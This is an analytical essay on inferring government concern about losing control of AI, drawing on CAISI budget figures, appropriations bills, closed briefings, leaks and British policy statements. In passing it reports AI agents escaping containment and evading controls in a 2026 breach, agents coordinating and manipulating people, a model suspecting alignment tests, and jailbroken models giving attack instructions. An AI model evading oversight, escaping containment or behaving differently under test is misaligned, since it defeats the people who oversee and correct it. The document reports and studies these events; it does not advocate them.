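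These statements generally don't bind an agency in law, though few agencies want to displease the legislators who set their budgets. To make a purpose binding, Congress puts it in the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft bill for fiscal 2027, reserves at least $16.4 million for enforcing trade duties against China. It also requires an economic development agency to spend its money in the amounts listed in a table in the explanatory statement, which gives that table legal force. A similar provision about containing AI agents would be much better evidence than favorable language in a report.

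One sign to look for is a dollar figure. For the bill that funds health and education, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats any item with a dollar amount in a committee report as a separate activity, and an agency that wants to move the money has to explain why. An auditor can therefore trace "$3 million for research on AI control", whereas "The committee encourages research on AI control" commits no money.

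### What CAISI has and what it would need

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $100 million. Most of them are correct, but they measure different things.

| Figure | What it is | Is it money CAISI can spend? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Most that Congress allowed for fiscal 2026 | Yes, if NIST allots it |
| $15 million | The $10 million plus half of a two-year loan | Yes, but part of it is temporary |
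| $20 million | Yearly authorisation in Obernolte's bill | No |
| $26 million | Estimated cost of a limited version of its assigned work | No |
| $27 million or $28 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | No |
| $84 million | Estimated cost of all its assigned work | No |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | No |

CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, which also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covers fiscal 2025 and 2026, so $5 million of it belongs to each year. Including the loan makes sense when estimating how many people CAISI can pay this year, but not when comparing its budget over time.

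Sources disagree about the size of the request for CAISI. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts it at $27 million, while a slide by Gates and Szakal, both NIST officials, shows CAISI's funding rising from $11 million to $28 million. The committee lists a $16.053 million increase for CAISI and a separate $0.947 million of adjustments to NIST's existing AI budget. Together with the $10 million that Congress provided, these come to exactly $27 million. The slide seems to count the adjustments twice, once in the starting figure and again in the increase.

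IFP reached its $84 million figure by estimating the staff, computing and contracts that CAISI's assigned tasks would require, after talking to organisations that do similar testing. IFP is also an advocate, and in April it signed a letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), asking House appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI. The other signatories included AI safety groups, a software industry association and the software company Workday, which suggests that organisations want a bigger CAISI for many reasons besides fear of losing control of AI. IFP's own case opens with cyberattacks.

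Obernolte proposed the $100 million in June and withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, he told a hearing that CAISI probably needed "closer to $100 million a year" and cited "the loss of control at OpenAI". That wording is some evidence that he took the incident seriously as a failure of control, but the figure is no evidence that he had changed his mind, since he had proposed the same amount before the breach. At the same hearing Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", but this is weak evidence because almost any official would say the same about almost any office.

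### The fiscal 2027 bills and the December deadline

House appropriators finished their bill on 15 May, two months before the breach. The House Appropriations Committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, lists $1.3 billion for NIST and has no line for CAISI. NIST's slides show that $725.4 million of the $1.3 billion is for its laboratories, slightly less than the president requested. To give CAISI its full increase, the House would have to take the money from other parts of NIST.

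The Senate's draft is dated 12 November, after both the breach and the September warnings, so it may be more informative. But its title page still has a June date with the day left blank, so staff may have written much of it earlier. Any sum for CAISI should appear in the NIST pages of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* and the House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), which is a committee report despite its title. The difference between the two figures would be more informative than either alone.

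Neither bill had become law by early December. In September, Congress had extended existing spending until 11 December, but *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that there was still no deal four days before that deadline. House leaders wanted a simple extension to 19 March, while the Senate was preparing a huge package that might also include the annual defence act, which could in turn include Pat Harrigan's AGI proposal.

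A funding extension normally keeps agencies at their old rate, which for CAISI would mean at most about $4.7 million for the 170 days to 19 March. Neither an extension nor a shutdown would be evidence of a decision about AI.

Funding extensions often include "anomalies", which give particular programmes more than the old rate. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the White House had asked for extra money for defence, including a missile shield, and for fighting wildfires, among other priorities. If CAISI got an anomaly, somebody senior must have used their influence to get it. If the text also mentioned the containment of AI agents, the anomaly would deserve a likelihood ratio of about 5 as evidence of concern about loss of control.

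### Estimating the share for loss of control

No American agency publishes how much it spends on loss of control. An outsider can estimate the amount by collecting everything an agency has published over a fixed period and sorting it with the test used for mandates: would the job, contract or experiment still be useful if every user were honest? Items that would be only partly useful go in a mixed pile.

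Suppose CAISI advertised 20 technical jobs in a year. Two were for studying whether models evade oversight, five were for testing AI agents in general, and 13 were for cyber, chemical or other work. The share of jobs concerned with loss of control is 10% if only the first two count, 35% if the five agent-testing jobs also count in full, and 22.5% if each of those five counts as half. Two people should sort the list separately, since their disagreements show how much the result depends on personal judgment.

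The most useful records vary by agency. CAISI is small and does much of its own work, so its job postings and published evaluations are a good start. Evaluations should be weighted by the effort they took, if that is known, because the same report might include a short test for deception and months of work on hacking. Published work also leaves out anything classified.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, mostly pays others to do research. Its calls for proposals describe what each programme is meant to achieve, and its budget documents give sums for many programmes. A contract is better evidence that the government is changing its mind than the call that preceded it. The obvious programme to watch for is the one on interpreting and controlling AI that the White House promised in its 2025 action plan.

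The National Science Foundation (NSF) publishes an abstract and an amount for each grant. Its calls for proposals are often so broad that a project on self-driving cars and one on deceptive models could both be funded as safe AI, so an analyst should classify the grants individually. The Department of Energy is the hardest of the four to track. Contractors run most of its national laboratories under very large general contracts, which reveal almost nothing about AI. The laboratories' job postings and the department's calls for research proposals are more specific.

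IFP's cost estimates can give a rough range for CAISI before anyone has done all this sorting. They divide CAISI's work into four parts, which together cost $52 million, excluding computing, contracts and support staff. The percentages below are assumptions.

| Part of CAISI's work | IFP's cost estimate | Share for loss of control: low, central, high |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing in expertise, including research on AI control | $3.5 million | 10%, 25%, 50% |
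| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 5%, 10%, 25% |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 0%, 10%, 20% |
| Sharing findings and working with industry | $10.2 million | 0%, 5%, 15% |
| All four | $52.0 million | 3%, 10%, 23% |

The low figures are based on what NIST said the 2027 money was for: cyber, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the general state of AI progress. Loss of control isn't on that list, but zero would be too low because NIST helped write October's guidance on control incidents. The high figures assume that much of the testing of AI agents is really about whether people can control them.

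These shares of a $15 million budget come to between $0.5 million and $3.5 million a year, with a central estimate of $1.5 million. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so this would pay for between one and ten people. The calculation assumes that CAISI divides its present budget the way IFP would divide a much larger one, and that computing and support costs are spread evenly. Either assumption could be wrong, but only very unusual assumptions would raise the estimate to 50 people.

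Staff numbers need checking separately from money. The 2027 request would pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST, but a funded post can stay empty for a year, and Kratsios told the July hearing how hard it is to recruit testers who could earn far more elsewhere. CAISI's team might also grow while its budget stays flat, because other agencies can lend it people without charging. The most useful figures are how many people are working on control and how many of them are permanent.

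### Traps in the figures

Funding can appear to rise when only the labels have changed. NIST's 2027 request sorts its laboratory funding into seven new categories, so comparing a new category with an old one of similar name may show growth that comes only from the reclassification. IFP notes that the technology fund made its loan before CAISI had its present name or tasks, and for a narrower purpose. It would be wrong to count the loan as a response to recent events.

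One-off sums distort budget cuts as well as increases. The budget request appears to cut NIST's main research account by 41.6%, but most of that drop comes from the end of $405 million in projects that members of Congress had added for a single year. Without those projects, the cut is about 14%.

Cyber budgets are the easiest to mistake for AI safety spending, but fear of hackers is enough to explain them. Money for using AI is even less relevant to losing control of it. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a pledge more than 300 times the size of CAISI's budget, but that money is for doing science with AI.

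Congress does not always fund what it authorises. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised nearly $16 billion for NSF in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9 billion. If Congress funded CAISI's $20 million authorisation at the same rate, CAISI would get about $11.6 million.

### Austerity or disbelief?

CAISI's $10 million doesn't necessarily mean that Congress doesn't believe in the danger of losing control of AI. The House bill would cut NSF by 20% and NIST by almost 30%, and an office that keeps its budget in a year like that may have powerful supporters.

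We can test this by comparing CAISI with programmes that faced the same pressure. The House bill would add $215 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, nearly doubling its budget. About a third of that increase would have raised CAISI from $10 million to the full $84 million. The Senate's draft would give the bureau less, $414.2 million, but that is still a rise of about 76%. So appropriators did find money for a goal they cared about, keeping American technology from China.

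The president's request would also almost triple CAISI's budget while cutting NIST's quantum work by $28 million and its biotechnology work by $19 million, so austerity alone doesn't explain it. The White House evidently wanted more testing of AI, but the reasons it gave were mostly about misuse and competition. Of the increase, $5 million was for evaluations and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". CAISI's growth would therefore be poor evidence that the government is worried about losing control of AI, and its small size is also poor evidence that the government doesn't believe in the risk.

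A third possibility is that CAISI couldn't sensibly spend much more yet. Export controls have an established bureaucracy that can spend new money quickly, while a testing centre has to find rare specialists first. Comparing teams inside CAISI can help rule this out in a way that comparing whole agencies can't, because its cyber testers and control researchers come from similar labour markets and work under the same budget. If neither team grows, austerity or hiring trouble could explain it. If the cyber team doubles while nobody joins the control team, the misuse-only explanation becomes much more plausible.

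Both the request and the House bill came before July, so neither reflects the Hugging Face breach. The administration can revise a request quickly when it wants to. On 12 November it asked for $30.1 billion to modernise air traffic control. Flights were grounded nationwide the next day, and by 17 November the request was $50.1 billion. CAISI's funding is unlikely to change as fast, because it doesn't face pressure from millions of angry passengers. But the fiscal 2028 request, due in 2027, will be the first that the White House settles after the breach. If it again pays for cyber, chemical and biological testing and doesn't mention control, a likelihood ratio of about 0.6 would be reasonable. That would lower a 20% estimate that the White House had become more worried to 13%.

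## Reading closed briefings and leaks

An official who hears something alarming about AI may discuss it in a closed briefing the same week, long before it affects a budget request. Outsiders can't listen in, so most of what they learn comes from people who were in the room and had some reason to talk.

Closed briefings keep out the press and public, but only some are classified. In a classified briefing, officials can share government secrets, and anyone who repeats them may be committing a crime. A senator who invites professors to a private, unclassified talk can usually tell reporters whatever he likes about it.

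### What outsiders can observe

An outsider can lawfully learn a fair amount about a closed briefing without asking anyone to break a confidence. Committees often announce that a briefing took place and who gave it. Reporters wait outside, see who comes out and ask for comments. Anyone can then compare the members' votes, bills and hearing questions from before and after the briefing.

The topic of a closed briefing is, on its own, weak evidence that a government is changing its mind. Whoever arranges the briefing chooses its subject, and members may attend because they are worried, curious or under orders from a party leader. We also can't infer from the topic what the audience concluded. A good briefing on the Hugging Face breach could convince a nervous senator that companies have the problem under control.

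A change of behaviour is better evidence, especially from someone who had been sceptical. For example, a senator who has opposed AI testing for two years might attend a briefing on the breach and then co-sponsor a bill requiring containment tests. The chance of her doing this might be 10% if she had become more worried about loss of control and 1% if she hadn't, a likelihood ratio of 10. For a senator who already wanted such tests, the chances might be 50% and 40%, a ratio of only 1.25. The analyst should still check whether the sceptic got something in return for her support, such as a colleague's vote on another bill.

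### What the briefings were about

The deputy defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and other senior officials gave about 70 senators a classified briefing on AI on 11 July 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, called it a "candid, wake up call", according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. He had told colleagues that it would cover how the United States was using AI for national security and what its adversaries were doing with it. That suggests the briefing focused on rivalry and misuse, though the officials may have discussed other risks too.

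Schumer and three colleagues, including the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds, had invited senators to the briefing, the second of three on AI. Three years later, Young and Rounds were still pressing the White House about AI, but mainly because of misuse. In September 2026, Young warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). In November, Rounds and a Democrat, Maria Cantwell, wrote to the director of national intelligence that AI was helping attackers exploit software flaws faster than organisations could respond (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

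The House demonstration of April 2026 was entirely about misuse. Researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre let members try "jailbroken" models, which lacked their usual safeguards. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that one model gave step-by-step instructions for attacking celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked another how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

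Members of the committee said the demonstration gave them new urgency about regulating AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, said that "guardrails need to be attached". Of these briefings, this one has the best evidence that it changed members' minds. But the models had done what their users asked, so the members' reaction is not evidence that anyone became more worried about losing control.

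OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings that same week. An aide told Axios that the briefings covered the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and Chinese copying of American models. In May Anthropic showed committee members Mythos, a model it had held back from full public release because of its hacking ability. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) has two anonymous accounts of that session. A committee aide stressed that federal agencies needed such models to find flaws before criminals and foreign adversaries did. The other source recalled a discussion of China, chips and safeguards, including how to develop future systems safely. The discussion of safe development could have included loss of control, but the rest was about misuse and competition.

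After the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman met senators privately on 29 July. He told reporters that they had discussed the hack "a little bit" but that it wasn't the focus (Rozen (2026), *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*). Altman had an obvious reason to play it down, so we can learn little about the senators from his account. We know more about the House Democrats who wrote to him and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 10 August, because they publicly asked both men to explain how their systems had escaped containment (Rozen (2026), *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*).

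Bernie Sanders's briefing for senators on 16 September was much more clearly about loss of control. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the breach. No one from the large AI companies was on the programme. On his way out, Hinton warned that there was "perhaps a year" left to set limits, according to a report in Greek, *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (Fourlis, 2026).

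| Briefing | Main subject, as far as outsiders know | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Classified Senate briefing, July 2023 | National security and adversaries' use of AI | Rivalry and misuse |
| Demonstration of jailbroken models, April 2026 | Terrorism and other crimes | Misuse |
| Classified staff briefings, April 2026 | Cybersecurity and Chinese copying | Misuse and rivalry |
| Mythos demonstration, May 2026 | Hacking, China and safeguards | Mostly misuse and rivalry |
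| Altman's meetings, July 2026 | New models, with some discussion of the breach | Unclear |
| Sanders's briefing, September 2026 | The breach and dangers to humanity | Loss of control |

Sanders unveiled his bill to ban superintelligence a week later, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). That is poor evidence that the briefing changed anyone's mind. He called the briefing because he was already alarmed, and he had probably started writing the bill well before it. It would be more useful to know whether Ruben Gallego attended, because two weeks later he asked at the "Rogue AI" hearing about AI communication that people can't interpret.

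Schumer requested a classified briefing for all senators two days before Sanders's event. Among other things, he wanted to hear how the administration assesses potentially severe risks from AI models. His statement didn't say when the briefing would happen or who would give it (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026)). A request like this is evidence about the person making it, but it doesn't show that the administration has anything alarming to tell him.

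### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, news organisations reported that the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that this "spooked" the agency and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

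The request is strong evidence that the NSA had become more worried about what AI can do. The administration had spent much of the year resisting calls to slow AI companies down, but now it was asking them to stop a promising line of research. The chance of such a request might have been 40% if NSA officials had come to think that AI might soon break widely used encryption, and 2% if they hadn't, a ratio of 20.

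It is much weaker evidence of concern about misalignment. An obedient model that discovers how to break a code creates the same problem, because people could use the discovery to read bank records or military messages. The agency's next steps also seem aimed at people. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, describes proposals to require security clearances for sensitive research, restrict what commercial users can do and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. None of these would make a model more likely to follow its developers' instructions, and the first look would also help the NSA with its ordinary work of breaking codes.

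An official worried about loss of control could support the pause because a model that can break encryption might be harder to contain, and might also be more willing in general to slow a company down. But fear of code-breaking and theft is enough to explain the request. The chance of the request might be 22% if the NSA had become more worried about loss of control and 20% if it hadn't, a ratio of 1.1. An initial 20% estimate that the NSA had become more worried would then rise to just under 22%.

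VandeHei also claims, perhaps more importantly, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". Rejecting a model because it had deceived its testers would be strong evidence of concern about loss of control, but outsiders could not distinguish that from rejecting a model only because it was very good at hacking, which would be almost no evidence of such concern.

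### How to grade a leak

An analyst has to decide whether a leak is true before using it as evidence of a government's beliefs. Five questions help, and the reports of the NSA's request are a good case to practise them on.

| Question | The NSA's request |
|---|---|
| What is the source's position and motive? | Unnamed people familiar with the matter. Companies might want to resist new rules, and officials might want to build support for them |
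| How many outlets have independent sources? | The Information, The New York Times, Axios and Reuters all added details, but their sources may overlap |
| Are there documents, or only recollections? | Mostly recollections, although the NSA reportedly gave companies its proposed rules |
| How did officials and companies respond? | No denial. Altman said the government was right to make such decisions |
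| Do later events fit? | Yes. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some encryption |

A source's position comes first because an honest source may still not know. An NSA manager would know whether the agency asked for a pause, while a junior researcher at OpenAI might know only that her project had stopped. Motive is harder to judge. In June an official told The Economist that the NSA's specialist hackers had lost access to Mythos, and The New York Times then reported further details (Defense One, 2026). An official who wanted that access back would have had a good reason to talk, but the claim could still be true, and the second report made it more likely.

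Counting outlets is less useful than tracing where each got its information. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) relied on one source, who named the two offices involved. The Information relied on two people who described Altman telling his staff about the request. If the Axios source had also heard the story from Altman, both articles would depend on him and wouldn't independently corroborate each other. Some articles add no new source. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) retells the Times story, so it shouldn't count as a second report.

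Documents are usually better evidence than recollections because other people can check the exact words. They can still mislead, because a genuine draft may be one of five versions and its author may have had no authority to approve it.

An intelligence agency's refusal to comment provides almost no evidence, because such agencies refuse to comment on almost everything. Altman's remarks on a podcast are more informative, because he could have denied the reports or stayed silent. He instead called AI code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to make such decisions.

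I would judge each detail separately. I would put the chance that the NSA asked at least one company to pause at about 95%, and the chance that Google brought its cryptography research to a standstill in November at perhaps 80%, because only the Reuters story included that claim. The accounts also differ slightly. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies paused, while the sources in The Jerusalem Post say that all three did.

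The chance that a leak is false reduces what it can tell us. Imagine a report that an agency secretly stopped a company's project because a model had evaded its testers. The agency might have a 30% chance of doing this if it had become more worried about loss of control and a 6% chance if it hadn't, so the act itself would have a ratio of 5. Now assume that half of such acts leak, and that there is a 3% chance of a false report when nothing happened. The ratio for the report is:

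(0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.03) ÷ (0.06 × 0.50 + 0.94 × 0.03) = 0.171 ÷ 0.0582, or about 2.9

If the chance of a false report is 10%, the ratio falls to 1.8. The effect is greatest for rare events, because there are many more occasions for a false report than for a true one.

### Trial balloons and leaks meant to stop a policy

Many leaks come from people who are trying to change a decision. Stephen Hess, a political scientist who had worked in the White House, sorted leaks by motive in *The Government/Press Connection* (1984). One of his types is the trial balloon, in which someone reveals a proposal to see how people react. He suspected that many of these leaks came from the proposal's opponents, because it is easier to stir up opposition to a plan than support for it.

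In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), law professor David Pozen distinguishes leaks from "plants", which are disclosures that the leadership has authorised but wants to look unofficial. Between the two is a large grey area of what he calls "pleaks", where an official has some freedom to talk but no clear permission. Pozen argues that governments tolerate many real leaks partly because doing so keeps plants believable. If they punished every unauthorised leaker, readers would assume that any anonymous official still talking was following orders. Readers can therefore infer very little from a source's anonymity about whether the president's staff wanted the story published.

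The leak behind the December report on the NSA's proposed rules could have been meant either to test reactions or to stop the rules. The agency had shared the proposals with companies, so people who disliked them had copies or knew what was in them. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. An analyst can conclude that somebody at the NSA thought the rules were worth proposing, but not that the government has decided to adopt them.

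A dispute between agencies can produce similar stories. According to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), The Washington Post reported in May that Commerce Department officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. Either side could have gained from publicity. They disagreed about who would test models, so the dispute is weak evidence of what either side thought about loss of control.

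A leak meant to stop a policy can be evidence that the policy has support, because people seldom bother to sabotage an idea that has none. But such leaks often make the policy sound more extreme or closer to adoption than it is. If the proposal then disappears, the analyst can't tell whether the leak stopped it or it was never likely to succeed.

### Why alarming briefings leak more

Alarming briefings are more likely to leak than reassuring ones, because members have more reason to talk about them and reporters are more interested. Outsiders who read only about leaked briefings will therefore think officials are hearing more bad news than they are.

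Officials might hold 20 closed briefings on loss of control, five of them alarming and 15 reassuring. If 40% of the alarming briefings leaked but only 5% of the reassuring ones did, newspapers would on average report two alarming briefings and 0.75 reassuring ones. About 73% of the leaked briefings would be alarming, compared with 25% of all the briefings.

To correct for this, the analyst divides the odds that a leaked briefing is alarming by the ratio of the two leak rates. Those odds are 2 to 0.75, or 2.67, and alarming briefings leak eight times as often as the others. Dividing 2.67 by 8 gives odds of 0.33, which again means that 25% of all the briefings were alarming. The answer depends heavily on the assumed leak rates. If alarming briefings leak only three times as often, the same coverage would mean that 47% were alarming.

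The bias also lowers the likelihood ratio of a single alarming leak. Suppose five of the 20 briefings would be alarming if officials had become more worried, and two if they hadn't. A reader who treats the leaked briefing as randomly chosen from the 20 would get a ratio of 2.5. But the chance that at least one alarming briefing leaks is 92% in the first case and 64% in the second, so the ratio is only 1.4.

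Nobody has good figures for these leak rates, but analysts can make better guesses. OpenAI told Axios that its April session with committee staff was one of several it held with House and Senate committees that week, along with one at the White House. An analyst could ask companies and committees for the number and general subject of such meetings, then count how many the press reported. Declassified records may show which older briefings the newspapers missed.

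The bias can favour reassurance as well as alarm. A White House that wants to promote AI has a reason to plant reassuring stories, while a senator who wants to ban superintelligence has a reason to publicise a frightening briefing. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported Sanders's briefing on 9 September, a week before it happened, and quoted his phrase "extraordinary dangers" in the summary.

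### Secrecy is not proof of alarm

A government's secrecy about AI doesn't prove that it is hiding something frightening, though some people assume it does. In August, for example, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures after the summer's breakouts. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still asking to see the White House's framework for testing models.

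The secrecy could have more ordinary explanations. Developers could train their models to pass a test if they knew exactly what was in it. Companies don't want competitors to read about their unreleased models, and foreign spies could use a list of the models' weaknesses. The framework might also have been unfinished or embarrassing. Lawmakers had already criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", and officials may want to hide it if they are improvising.

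Suppose an intelligence agency would keep its tests of AI models secret 95% of the time if it was alarmed about loss of control and 90% of the time if it wasn't. Secrecy would then be only 1.06 times as likely if the agency was alarmed, which makes it very weak evidence of alarm. Publication would be half as likely (5% versus 10%), so it would be evidence against alarm. If secrecy raises the probability that the agency is alarmed, publication has to lower it. An analyst who treats both secret and published tests as signs of alarm will become more confident that the agency is alarmed whatever it does.

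A change in what an agency keeps secret is more informative than secrecy itself. If CAISI kept publishing its cyber evaluations but stopped publishing tests of whether agents evade oversight, the results might have become worrying, or the centre might have lost the staff who ran the tests.

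## Reading the signs in Britain, the European Union and China

American officials argue in public, so outsiders have plenty of evidence about what individuals think. Other governments settle more of their differences in private. A British minister who disagrees with the cabinet is supposed to keep quiet or resign, and China's leaders rarely let outsiders see their disagreements. Outsiders therefore have fewer signals to collect, but one authoritative document can be better evidence than dozens of statements from members of Congress.

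### What carries weight in Britain

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons controls most of the House's timetable and usually gets its bills through. A clause in a government bill is therefore much better evidence of coming law than a clause in an American senator's bill. A bill from a backbencher or a peer is weaker evidence, because few such bills become law without the government's support.

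Written ministerial statements are stronger evidence than speeches but weaker than government bills. Officials usually check the wording across departments, and the ministerial code expects ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament to offer their resignation. Select committees investigate subjects but don't handle bills. The government normally has two months to answer their reports in writing, so MPs worried about AI can use a report to make it take a position.

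Parliament has been interested in the subject since at least 2023, when the Commons science committee included an "existential" challenge in its list of twelve that AI posed. In September 2026 members of the House of Lords wanted ministers to have emergency powers such as an AI "kill switch", according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). That is evidence of what those peers think, but the government's reply would be better evidence of what ministers think.

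Andy Burnham became prime minister only in July 2026. If his government sounds more worried about losing control of AI than its predecessor did, the difference may come from the change of prime minister rather than from anyone changing their mind. Evidence of a change of mind would have to show that Burnham himself takes loss of control more seriously than he did on 1 July.

### The institute's work after its renaming

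In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but the institute continued to study loss of control. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists autonomous behaviour among the subjects it tests, alongside cyber, biology and chemistry. The institute's staff also help run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

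The institute's work on oversight is the clearest sign that it cares about more than misuse. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on the institute's interviews with 25 experts about whether people will still be able to audit AI systems, monitor them and investigate incidents. In December the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of its tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so good results become less reassuring. This matters far more to someone worried about the model's own behaviour than to someone worried about hackers.

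The institute also has money for this work. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year, more than eight times what CAISI received. That July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. The fund has since grown to about £27 million, although part of that comes from companies and charities, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

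All this is strong evidence that the institute takes loss of control seriously. But the institute was studying the subject long before July 2026, so this is weak evidence of a change since then, and it doesn't show that ministers were listening.

### Whether its view reached ministers

The government's public position changed in steps over the autumn. On 7 September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), gave Parliament a frank account of the summer's incidents, including one at the institute. He described agents that got around technical controls, coordinated in their hundreds and tried to get people to do things the agents' operators hadn't intended.

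But he treated these mainly as security failures, and wrote that good practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He also noted that every organisation the agents affected had met the cybersecurity standards in its jurisdiction, which makes his first point less reassuring. He thought the risk to the public from loss of control could be significant if AI advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it.

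On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) went further, listing "AI loss of control risk" among the reasons to consider strengthening a cybersecurity bill. It defined this risk as autonomous systems evading human oversight. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan said the prime minister had given him a seat at the cabinet table. He also told AI companies that they shouldn't release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks.

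The most important step came at the end of November, when the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They said that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

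The letter is dated 29 November. The next day Burnham read out the letter's conclusion to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he included the directors' caveat that they "remain highly uncertain". He quoted the judgement that AI could outpace people's ability to control it "on the current course". In September Narayan had raised this only as a possibility.

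So the institute's view reached the prime minister almost word for word. The institute had also become more willing to give such a view. When it published its first trends report in December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* praised "huge strides" in safeguards and explained that the report wasn't intended to make policy recommendations. The contrast is a little unfair, because those safeguards were largely protection against jailbreaks, and so against misuse, and such protection can improve while AI gets harder to control.

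It is harder to judge whether Burnham believes what he read out. His office asked the institute to publish the letter, which arrived the day before his committee appearance and was probably part of the plan for it. He had other reasons to talk about AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The week before he appeared, a cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and he told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack.

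The cyberattack would explain a speech about hackers, but not why Burnham spent so much of his speech on AI that builds itself. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want and that people can notice when it goes wrong and step in, and the last is keeping AI away from "bad actors".

Suppose Burnham had a 50% chance of making an appearance like this if he had become more worried about loss of control, and a 12% chance if he hadn't. The ratio is about 4, which would raise a 20% estimate that he had become more worried to 51%. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but this was part of the same announcement, so it shouldn't count as a separate signal. The committee's later decisions could count, particularly if it spends time on containing AI agents when there is no new incident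 in the news.

### British money and the missing AI bill

Narayan's September statement included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The second would be useful even if no user had bad intentions. He didn't say how the money would be divided, but even a tenth of it, £11.5 million, would be about ten times the central estimate of CAISI's annual spending on loss of control, though the British money may cover several years.

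The £500 million in the November Budget is a much weaker signal despite its size. It covers testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Fear of hackers would explain nearly all of this spending, so its likelihood ratio should stay close to 1 until the government publishes a breakdown.

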